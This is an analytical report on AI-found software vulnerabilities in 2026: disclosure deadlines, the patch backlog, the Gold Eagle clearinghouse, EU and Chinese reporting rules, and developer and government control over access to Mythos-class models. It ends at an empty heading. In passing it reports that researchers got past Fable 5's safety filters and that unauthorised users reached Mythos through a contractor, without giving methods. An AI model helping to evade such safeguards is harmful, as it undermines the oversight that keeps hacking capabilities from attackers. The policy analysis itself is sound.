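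Attackers react to a publication within minutes. On 20 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by up to 70% of websites, announced a coming patch for critical flaws that let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. In ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*, the head of the internet company Cloudflare describes thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and later millions. Some attackers evidently knew about the flaws already, so withholding the announcement would not have protected everyone. Nobody has said that an AI model found these flaws.

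### Report, repair, publish

Researchers call the usual compromise coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, the maker gets a fixed period to write a patch, and the finder publishes once the patch is out or the period ends. Without a deadline, a maker could leave its customers exposed for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, helped make 90 days the standard deadline. If the maker doesn't answer, or a flaw affects many products, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.

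Anthropic gives makers 90 days for flaws that it reports before the end of 2026. For later reports, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the period to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. A serious flaw that the company reports on 4 January 2027 would follow this timetable:

- 4 January: Anthropic sends the report, with a suggested patch if it has one.
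- 19 January: If the maintainer hasn't replied, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
- 3 February: The 30 days end and Anthropic publishes, unless a maintainer who is making progress has asked for 14 more days.
- If the maintainer releases a patch early, say on 20 January: Anthropic can disclose the flaw then, but generally holds back the full technical details until 19 February so that users have time to install the patch.

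If attackers are already using a flaw, the period shrinks to 7 days, which can be extended by 7 more. Anthropic also commits to trying to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. Anthropic set this policy itself and can change it.

### What thousands of flaws do to the timetable

In May, Anthropic wrote that progress on software security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. Anthropic (2026) also publishes a running count of flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The table compares the 2 November count with the May figures from Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic*.

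| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three a day. The number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

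Some of the delay is normal, because a flaw reported in October may not get its patch until December, but this can't explain most of it. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have been open in November, more than five months later and well past the 90 days. But the count includes some real bugs that maintainers have decided not to fix, for instance because an attacker could hardly reach the code.

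Many possible flaws also wait for review before they reach maintainers. Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce them and discard the false ones. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94% of them. If the same share of the rest were real, there would be nearly 30,000 more flaws. The share may well be lower, since the firms review the most serious ones first. Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports that had passed this review. It sent another 3,225 without the independent check, in some cases because the maintainers wanted every report.

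Maintainers were already struggling with worthless AI-generated bug reports from other people. Several told Anthropic that they had very little capacity left, and some asked it to slow down, according to the company's May update as quoted in an article on longform.social. Slower reporting protects these volunteers, but they learn later about flaws that Anthropic has already found, and those flaws stay in the software for longer.

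The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it "fishy" that so few flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. Part of his objection still stands, because the digital fingerprints Anthropic now lists cover only 7,349 findings, less than a fifth of the total. The security company VulnCheck analysed the findings about five months into the project and counted 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic doesn't give reasons for individual withdrawals, so they are hard to interpret.

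The figures make the shorter deadlines for 2027 look risky. If Anthropic enforced a 30-day limit on maintainers who have been taking more than five months, it would publish many flaws that have no patch. The best argument for the change is that secrecy is becoming less useful. If models as good as Mythos Preview become widely available, attackers can find the same flaws themselves, and a long embargo would mostly keep defenders from knowing about them. This argument is stronger for a large software company with paid engineers than for a project run by two volunteers, and the policy gives Anthropic enough discretion to treat them differently.

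### Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days to help with this backlog, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop people from scanning the same software twice, check reported flaws, decide which to repair first and help distribute patches.

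The administration launched the initiative on 14 July, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. It uses "existing authorities and resources" (White House, 2026), so the launch brought no new legal powers. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't direct companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

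According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, Gold Eagle takes in large volumes of AI-assisted reports, checks them, merges the duplicates and then discloses the flaws through VINCE, Carnegie Mellon's online platform for finders, makers and coordinators. But an editor at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE takes in the reports first, then software ranks them and CERT/CC decides which to pursue.

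Almost anyone can submit a flaw. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* is open to people without an account, but since 17 November anyone who wants CISA to act must use the agency's new platform, VINCE-NT. Submitting a flaw is separate from taking part in Gold Eagle. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* tells water utilities that their industry's information-sharing body is involved in Gold Eagle and that they can apply by email to join directly. In its *Gold Eagle Initiative*, the law firm McDonald Hopkins could not tell whether the system would be open to all organisations.

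It is less clear who sees the flaws. According to an official cited in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, engineers from government and industry sort and fix them together, and the clearinghouse's administrators were still building a way to distribute them without leaks. At the launch, the White House didn't name the companies involved or explain how it would protect the data.

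That protection matters because a list of unpatched flaws is valuable to an attacker. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, asked Cybersecurity Dive why anyone would hack a thousand projects "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that an intruder got into part of the systems of the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau in late November. The Treasury leads the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, but the article reports no connection between Gold Eagle and the breach.

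Moussouris also doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts, and thinks reports could wait weeks or months. Alex Stamos, the security chief of a company that sells AI tools for securing code, sees no need for the clearinghouse, because Congress gave the job to CISA and private projects are doing it well. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thinks finders have become good enough at validating their own reports, and Anthropic's 94% figure supports him. He does see a role for the government in telling people what to do about a flaw, and officials know better than any company which systems foreign hackers are targeting.

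Anthropic's counts suggest that a clearinghouse would help most if it had engineers to write and test patches for shared components. Finding flaws is no longer the slow part, and a system that only forwards more reports would lengthen the maintainers' queue. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* quotes Tonya Ugoretz, a former FBI cyber official now at the consultancy PwC, who has a similar worry that organisations gain little from a flood of technical findings if they lack the staff to act on them.

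### What a bank risks by submitting a flaw

Two days after the launch, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submitting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. If a bank uses a model to find a serious flaw in its payment software and submits it, the submission creates a dated record that the bank knew about the flaw. If thieves use the flaw six weeks later and the bank hasn't fixed it, its customers' lawyers and its examiners will want that record.

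The order gives contributors no protection. The senior official who briefed The Record and other reporters came closest to addressing this, saying that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 made Gold Eagle possible and that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act's renewal.

That law gives a bank much of the protection it would want. It treats a description of a software vulnerability as a "cyber threat indicator". Nobody can sue a company for sharing one in the way the law prescribes, the public can't obtain it through a freedom-of-information request, and agencies may not use it to take enforcement action against the company's lawful activities.

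The protection, however, covers only the act of sharing, so a customer can still sue over the theft, and an examiner can still learn the same facts in an ordinary inspection. A company that shares with the federal government generally has immunity only if it uses a channel that the Department of Homeland Security runs, and it is unclear whether a clearinghouse under the Treasury counts. Wiley Rein's lawyers advise companies unsure of their coverage to look for other protection, such as contract terms with Gold Eagle.

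The law's protections are also temporary and run only to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend them through 2035, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed in July. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

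Banks also take a risk by staying out. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* expect that bank regulators may eventually look at whether a bank takes part, or at least whether it considers what the clearinghouse sends out. Cautious banks might therefore sensibly choose to receive Gold Eagle's warnings without submitting anything, though this would be bad for the clearinghouse.

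### Two duties to report, in Europe and China

The EU and China both require product makers to report flaws to the authorities, but at very different stages. Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which has applied since 11 September 2026, requires manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report a vulnerability only if it is "actively exploited", meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

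Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The requirement is in Article 7 of the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities. The report covers the product, its versions, the technical features of the flaw and the harm it could do. The ministry's platform passes the information to the national computer-emergency centre and to a notification centre under the police.

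| | EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Chinese regulations, Article 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Makers of network products |
| Which flaws | Only those that attackers are already using | All, including flaws that nobody has exploited |
| First deadline | 24 hours | Two days |
| Who receives the report | A national computer-emergency team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The industry ministry, which shares it with other state bodies |
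| Telling users | The maker must inform affected users of the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do | The maker must inform users who need to update, and help them |

The difference becomes large when a model finds the flaws. If Anthropic reports a hundred unknown flaws to a manufacturer and attackers have used two of them, a European manufacturer must report only those two, while a Chinese one must report all hundred within two days, almost certainly before it has repaired them. Since many products share the same open-source components, some of those flaws will also exist in Western banks and power grids. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that Chinese state hackers' growing use of unknown flaws was probably connected to the Chinese rule, but it offered no direct proof.

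China also limits how finders may disclose flaws. Article 9 bars them from giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. It also bars them from publishing a flaw before there is a patch, unless they have consulted the maker and the authorities. A Chinese AI company whose model found an unpublished flaw in American software could therefore report it to the American maker but not to Gold Eagle.

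The European rule has drawn a milder form of the same criticism. In 2023, more than 50 security specialists warned in an open letter that a duty to report unpatched flaws within 24 hours would give many government bodies a list that spies would want. The final act lets the national team that receives a notice delay passing it to other countries for good security reasons. It also limits the danger by requiring reports only of flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

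Neither rule puts a duty on the developer of the model that found the flaw. Under the act's timetable, fines for breaching Article 14 apply only from December 2027 and can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

### When the government knows and the maker doesn't

The United States has no equivalent duty on makers, but its agencies find flaws of their own and have to decide whether to tell anyone. A flaw in a foreign army's software is useful to American spies until someone patches it, and the same software may run American hospitals. The agencies settle this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter that the White House published in November 2017:

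1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, one not publicly known, submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it. The NSA runs the secretariat.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and those with a stake have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, their experts try to reach a consensus within seven business days. Failing that, a board of agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary.
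4. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, someone normally tells the maker within seven business days. If it decides to keep the flaw, it looks at it again every year.

The board includes the CIA, the Pentagon, and the departments of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security. It weighs how widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how valuable it is for spying, and how likely others are to find it.

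The best-known failure predates the charter. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it, and a month later attackers built that tool into WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In January 2020, by contrast, the NSA chose to tell Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and took public credit for the report.

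CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* says the equities board doesn't rule on reports the agency collects from outsiders under its disclosure policy, so no one can vote to keep them secret. It is unclear whether this exemption covers everything that enters Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the Treasury leads and CISA only helps to run. The law firm Steptoe lists the director of the NSA among the clearinghouse's members.

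The sharper conflict comes from the government's early access to models under section 3 of the June order. For up to 30 days, only the developer and the government would be able to use a model to look for flaws, and one of the agencies involved, the NSA, has the job of breaking into foreign networks. The order doesn't require officials to tell a software maker about flaws they find with the model. It does allow for "use" and "nondisclosure" requirements on the government's access, so a developer could ask for a ban on searching other companies' software, or for a promise to report any flaws found. Nobody outside the government and the developers knows whether any developer has asked for such terms.

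Under the charter, such a flaw should go to the equities board, but agreements with private companies, including nondisclosure agreements, can limit the government's freedom to disclose it. A badly drafted confidentiality clause, meant to protect a developer's model, could also stop the government from telling the company that needs to fix the flaw.

The NSA's expertise is still a good reason to involve it, and the agency also works on defence. In July, it and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain joined CISA in publishing *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). Doc McConnell, a former CISA official, raised a different objection to the secrecy, telling Federal News Network that classified benchmarks and nondisclosure rules would delay defenders' access to the models.

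Better models also weaken the case for keeping a flaw secret. In 2017, researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders independently found about 6% of a stock of secret flaws in a year, while Schneier and two colleagues put the figure at 15% to 20% for the software they examined. At either rate, a spy agency could expect most of the flaws it held to stay secret for a year. Both estimates predate models that can search a whole operating system for $20,000. If several companies and at least one foreign government have such models, others will probably soon find the same flaws that the NSA finds with them, and the board should disclose more of those flaws.

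It would also have to work much faster, because Anthropic reported as many flaws in about two days as agencies disclosed in all of 2023. Agencies disclosed 39 that year, according to the government's first public summary of the process, which did not include the number they kept secret.

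## Access terms set by the developer, and governments that had to ask

On 15 July 2026, the Federal Reserve's new chair, Kevin Warsh, told a Senate committee that he was still trying to get access to Mythos Preview, fourteen weeks after the heads of the Fed and the Treasury had warned bank executives about it. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews.com republished. Anthropic had picked the first users in April through private agreements, and no law required a public authority to approve the list. Government bodies that wanted the model had to ask for it, much as a hospital or a software company would.

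### How a developer controls access

Access terms settle six things, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the current rules for security professionals, covers all of them:

- Who gets in: Anthropic checks identities. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and an organisation gives its registration number.
- In what order: Selected organisations got Mythos Preview in April. Other security professionals could apply for Mythos-class models from October.
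- For which uses: Each of three tiers permits more dangerous work than the one below. By default, members may work only on their own organisation's systems, and serving clients needs a separate approval.
- With which safeguards: The filters block less in the higher tiers, but extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data are forbidden in all of them.
- Under what monitoring: Anthropic keeps records of use, for 30 days by default with Mythos models, and its staff can review what automated checks flag. Some customers have an exemption.
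- Who can withdraw access: Anthropic can, "at any time in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
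| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 |

The contract gives Anthropic the right to enforce these rules, and because Anthropic controls the servers, it can do so immediately. A customer's administrator links a group of users to the tier that Anthropic has approved, and the servers then apply that tier's filters to the group's requests. On Anthropic's developer platform, a customer that exceeds its user limit loses the special access for every group until it is back within the limit. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the more widely available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so the main difference between them is what the filters let through.

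A researcher writing in AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described their experience with an earlier version of the programme. The filters blocked the researcher's work in the morning, and Anthropic approved an application that afternoon. The work was the same, but Anthropic now knew who was doing it. A defender's request can look identical to an attacker's, and checking identity deals with this problem as long as the check is sound and the person doesn't misuse the access later.

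An applicant that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, to the same company.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It gave them Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Many partners had been using it for several weeks when Anthropic announced the programme.

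The company promised up to $100 million in free credits. Split evenly among about 50 organisations, that would be $2 million each, enough for about a hundred searches as large as the one that found the OpenBSD flaw. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. Mythos 5.2 starts at about a third of those prices, so for most organisations getting admitted is probably a bigger obstacle than paying.

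Partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days. Anthropic set that deadline itself, and nobody outside the company could have enforced it.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors with few members in the first group. Many were suppliers whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*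 (2026), so outsiders cannot check how well it applied this criterion.

Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. This condition was reasonable because unauthorised users had reached Mythos through an outside contractor in April, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. For the two higher tiers, the October rules require controls including phishing-resistant logins, devices managed by the organisation and background checks on staff, but applicants attest to these controls themselves.

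Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program on 6 October and moved existing members to the top tier. These members did not need new approval for the models they were already using.

### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets users who verify their identity do security work that the ordinary product would refuse. According to the newsletter AppSec Santa, on 30 April the company restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, to verified defenders. OpenAI had earlier mocked Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted in the newsletter.

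At first, Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public, including abilities unrelated to hacking, while OpenAI sold its general model widely and reserved a more permissive version for people it had vetted. Anthropic moved to a similar arrangement on 9 June, when it announced Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for wider release with filters against hacking.

GPT-6 Astra's limits also depend on the user, since the model refuses more readily when an account looks high-risk. OpenAI also appears to keep a separate version for security work. Anthropic compares its models with GPT-6 Astra on coding and office tasks, but with "GPT-6 Cyber" on a hacking test. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on that test and GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but each company used its own set of tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of which model is stronger.

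Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access gives the two developers a new kind of power over the security industry. Security companies now compete on which models they can use, as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the start, while competitors outside the programme had to sell against them without it. There is a good reason to include both companies, since they protect many customers. But Anthropic also earns money from the companies it admits, and Amazon and Google are among its largest investors. Anthropic may have chosen its partners purely on security grounds, but no independent party had to confirm that.

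### How long the head start lasts

Developers justify selective access mainly by saying it gives defenders time. Anthropic argues that other companies will soon have models as good at hacking, and that some may release theirs without safeguards. Defenders who get such a model first have what Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) calls "a window of time" to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool.

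The argument works only if the window is longer than the time needed to fix the flaws and install the patches. In June, Anthropic still estimated that its rivals would catch up in six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. At least one rival was faster, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's April result on the British AI Security Institute's simulated company network in May, although a later version of Mythos Preview had pulled ahead by then.

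A rival's model does not end the head start if its filters hold. The more important date is when attackers can get an equally good model without filters, most likely an open-weight one. If the gap is four to six months, as the NCSC estimates, open-weight models would have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and October 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that CNBC reported was ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on some benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not necessarily test hacking, so the head start could have lasted longer, but it would be unwise to plan on much more than half a year.

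Half a year is enough time for a company that can scan and patch its own code, but not for much open-source software. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and many also used Mythos Preview to write the patches. By 2 November, open-source maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

The best reply to this objection is that defenders get a new head start with each new model. When attackers have a model like Mythos Preview, members of the programme have Mythos 5.2. Defenders who use the newest model stay ahead as long as it finds flaws that older ones miss. This helps only those with access, though, and only while developers keep giving defenders the strongest model first.

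### Who is left out

After the June widening, about 200 organisations had access. Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so it had reached about one in a thousand at best. The programme was more useful than that ratio suggests, because a single repair at Microsoft or in the Linux kernel protects everyone who installs it. But suppliers cannot repair software that a hospital or a city water company wrote for itself or set up badly, and organisations outside the programme still have to install each patch quickly.

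Since August, Anthropic has tried to reach more defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Customers on its Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, a product that lists flaws and suggests patches. Partners are building the model into their own security tools in a similar way. Users of these tools might get a patch but could not ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model.

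This seems to suit a small hospital better than a place in Glasswing would, because the hospital probably has nobody who could run break-in tests with an AI model. But it came more than four months after the first partners got access, and the hospital still needs staff to review and install the patches.

### American agencies wait in line

The agencies best placed to judge Mythos Preview were the first to get it. CAISI was reportedly testing the model in April. The NSA was using it by 19 April, according to two people who spoke to Axios, one of whom said that use of the model was spreading within the Pentagon. At the time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. Axios could not establish what the NSA did with the model, but most other organisations with access were using it to look for weaknesses in their own networks.

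Anthropic had briefed CISA on Mythos, but sources told Axios on 21 April that the agency was not among the organisations with access. CISA could therefore not try the model on the kind of system a hospital or a water company runs, though it could pass on a warning about it. The sources could not say whether the recent upheaval and cuts at CISA had slowed the agency down.

Other departments needed Anthropic to grant them access and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal technology, to set the conditions. On Tuesday 14 April, the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, told cabinet departments by email that OMB was setting up protections so that they could begin using Mythos, according to a Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald. Gizmodo's *White House Is Reportedly Ready to Drop Its Anthropic Beef* lists the recipients as Defense, Treasury,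 Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State.

The email did not say that any department would get access, or when. An OMB official then told reporters that the review was "not giving access to anything to agencies", according to Nextgov's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). Barbaccia had been talking with companies and intelligence agencies about safeguards for a possible modified version of the model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House and Anthropic were meanwhile negotiating access terms. They could do so despite the Pentagon's ban because Anthropic could still do business with the rest of the government while the court case continued.

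The Treasury was among those asking for access to Mythos. Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic’s Mythos model* reported that it wanted to look for vulnerabilities the model might be able to exploit, a week after Bessent had warned the banks. By then, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were already testing the model internally, with encouragement from administration officials, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026).

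### The Federal Reserve

The Fed waited at least 99 days for access, from 7 April to Warsh's testimony on 15 July. The June expansion of access did not include the Fed, which surprised Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum Group. He told CNBC that one would expect the institution that guides all the others to be "front and center". Neither Anthropic nor the Fed commented, and CNBC could not establish whether the Fed had since gained access.

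It is unclear who was keeping the Fed out. Warsh said that he had been sharing his views "with authorities across the government" and asking for access to a range of new models for the Fed and other institutions. That suggests he thought other officials had a say in the decision. This was plausible by July, because the Commerce Department had intervened in access to Anthropic's newer models in June. But it does not explain why the Fed lacked access in April and May, when Anthropic still formally decided who was on the list.

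The Fed could probably begin to repair its weaknesses without the model, though CNBC doubted it. The Fed receives patches from Microsoft, Cisco and other Glasswing members like any other customer, and weaker models can also find flaws. But it also runs Fedwire, the system through which American banks settle large payments with each other, and outside suppliers cannot repair code that the Fed's own staff wrote. Warsh therefore had reason to worry about cyberattacks. On the day of the hearing, *US Fed's Warsh says most instant concern is cyber attack* (Roland, 2026) reported that his most immediate concern was an attack by a foreign country or terrorists.

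The delay also affected the Fed's supervision of banks, because its examiners have to judge whether a bank is doing enough about the flaws that such models find. For at least three months, the examiners had not used Mythos Preview, although several of the banks had.

### Europe and other allies

Unlike other foreign governments, Britain had early access, because its AI Security Institute already had a testing agreement with Anthropic. The institute published its evaluation within days of the launch. The European Union had no comparable early access. On 17 April, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Anthropic was in talks with the EU about its models, including advanced ones it had not released in Europe, Fortune reported.

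ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and NATO reportedly got access when Anthropic widened Glasswing on 2 June, eight weeks after the launch. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) attributes this to the Financial Times. Latent Space's news digest entry *Expanding Project Glasswing* adds that Anthropic planned to give access to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and to the South Korean groups Samsung and SK. The entry cites unnamed sources, so its list is less certain than the reports about ENISA and NATO.

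ENISA can use a model to check its own systems and advise member states, but its access does not extend to Europe's governments. A national bank supervisor or an electricity company needs its own permission. ENISA's access is also separate from the Commission's legal power to examine a model. A regulator evaluates a model to learn how dangerous it is, while a defender wants to run it every day on its own code.

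### What a government without a leading developer can offer or threaten

Skilled testers are probably the most useful thing such a government can offer. The British institute, which got the model early, gives Anthropic an outside evaluation that is more credible than the company's own. Governments can also offer contracts or information about which systems foreign hackers are targeting. Some have industries that AI companies depend on. Samsung and SK make much of the memory that AI chips need, which may or may not have helped them get onto Anthropic's reported list. A government that Anthropic turns away can ask another developer, such as OpenAI, or wait for an open-weight model, which it can run without anyone's permission.

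The EU's main threat is a fine or exclusion from a large market. This works well against a company that wants to sell a model in Europe, but much less well against one that is withholding it. A ban on selling Mythos Preview in April would have cost Anthropic almost nothing. Restricting its other European business would cost it far more, but the Commission would need a breach of the law, and declining to share a model with a government agency is not obviously one.

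Threats could even make access harder to get. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company judges an organisation's eligibility partly by the laws where it operates and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. A government that gave itself the power to take over companies' access to AI models might therefore make every company in the country less likely to qualify. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, which include many of the contractors governments rely on for cyber defence.

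By October, a government security team could apply for Red Team Access through a published procedure, which was clearer than anything the Fed had in July. The team gives its name, leader and rough size, confirms that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and supplies evidence of skill, such as professional certificates. A finance ministry may find it undignified to supply much the same information as a private company's own testing team.

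### Whether Washington limits sharing with allies

No published part of the American testing framework forbids a developer from sharing a model with an ally. The June order does not require trusted partners to be American, and it is unclear from press accounts of the August framework whether foreign governments can qualify. Participation is voluntary, so a developer could in principle stay out and give its model to any ally, unless another law, such as export control, prohibited it.

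The American government takes part in decisions about access for foreign organisations. Anthropic reviews every new application for its top tier "in collaboration with the US government", and says that it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible at home and abroad. When it restored access to Mythos 5 after the June export controls, it began with American organisations that the government had approved. A French or Japanese electricity company that wants to test its grid with the fewest restrictions must therefore pass an Anthropic review that involves American officials. Anthropic has published what evidence applicants must send, but not what those officials look for or whether they can reject an application.

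## Access terms imposed by order: the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter ordering it to get a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. The restrictions lasted 18 days. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had issued an order disclaiming any licensing of AI models.

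### From launch to lifting

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, which had filters, was for general sale, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, was for a small number of Glasswing partners. No law required government approval for the release of Fable 5, but someone close to the company said that Anthropic had tested it with the government beforehand and received approval to release it, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

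By Friday 12 June, officials had heard that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's filters. An administration official told Axios that the government tried to get Anthropic to pause the models, failed, and then sent the letter. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, as Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported from a copy. Late that evening, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

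Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily after that. On 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls. *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, in iTnews, reports that they accepted that the models could find flaws and write working exploits, but pointed out that other models could too. Four days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and his legal authority.

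Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. He let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed blocked, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

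Mythos 5 returned more slowly than Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still coordinating with the government about Glasswing partners outside the approved group, both domestic and foreign. By then Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any of them.

### Why Americans lost access too

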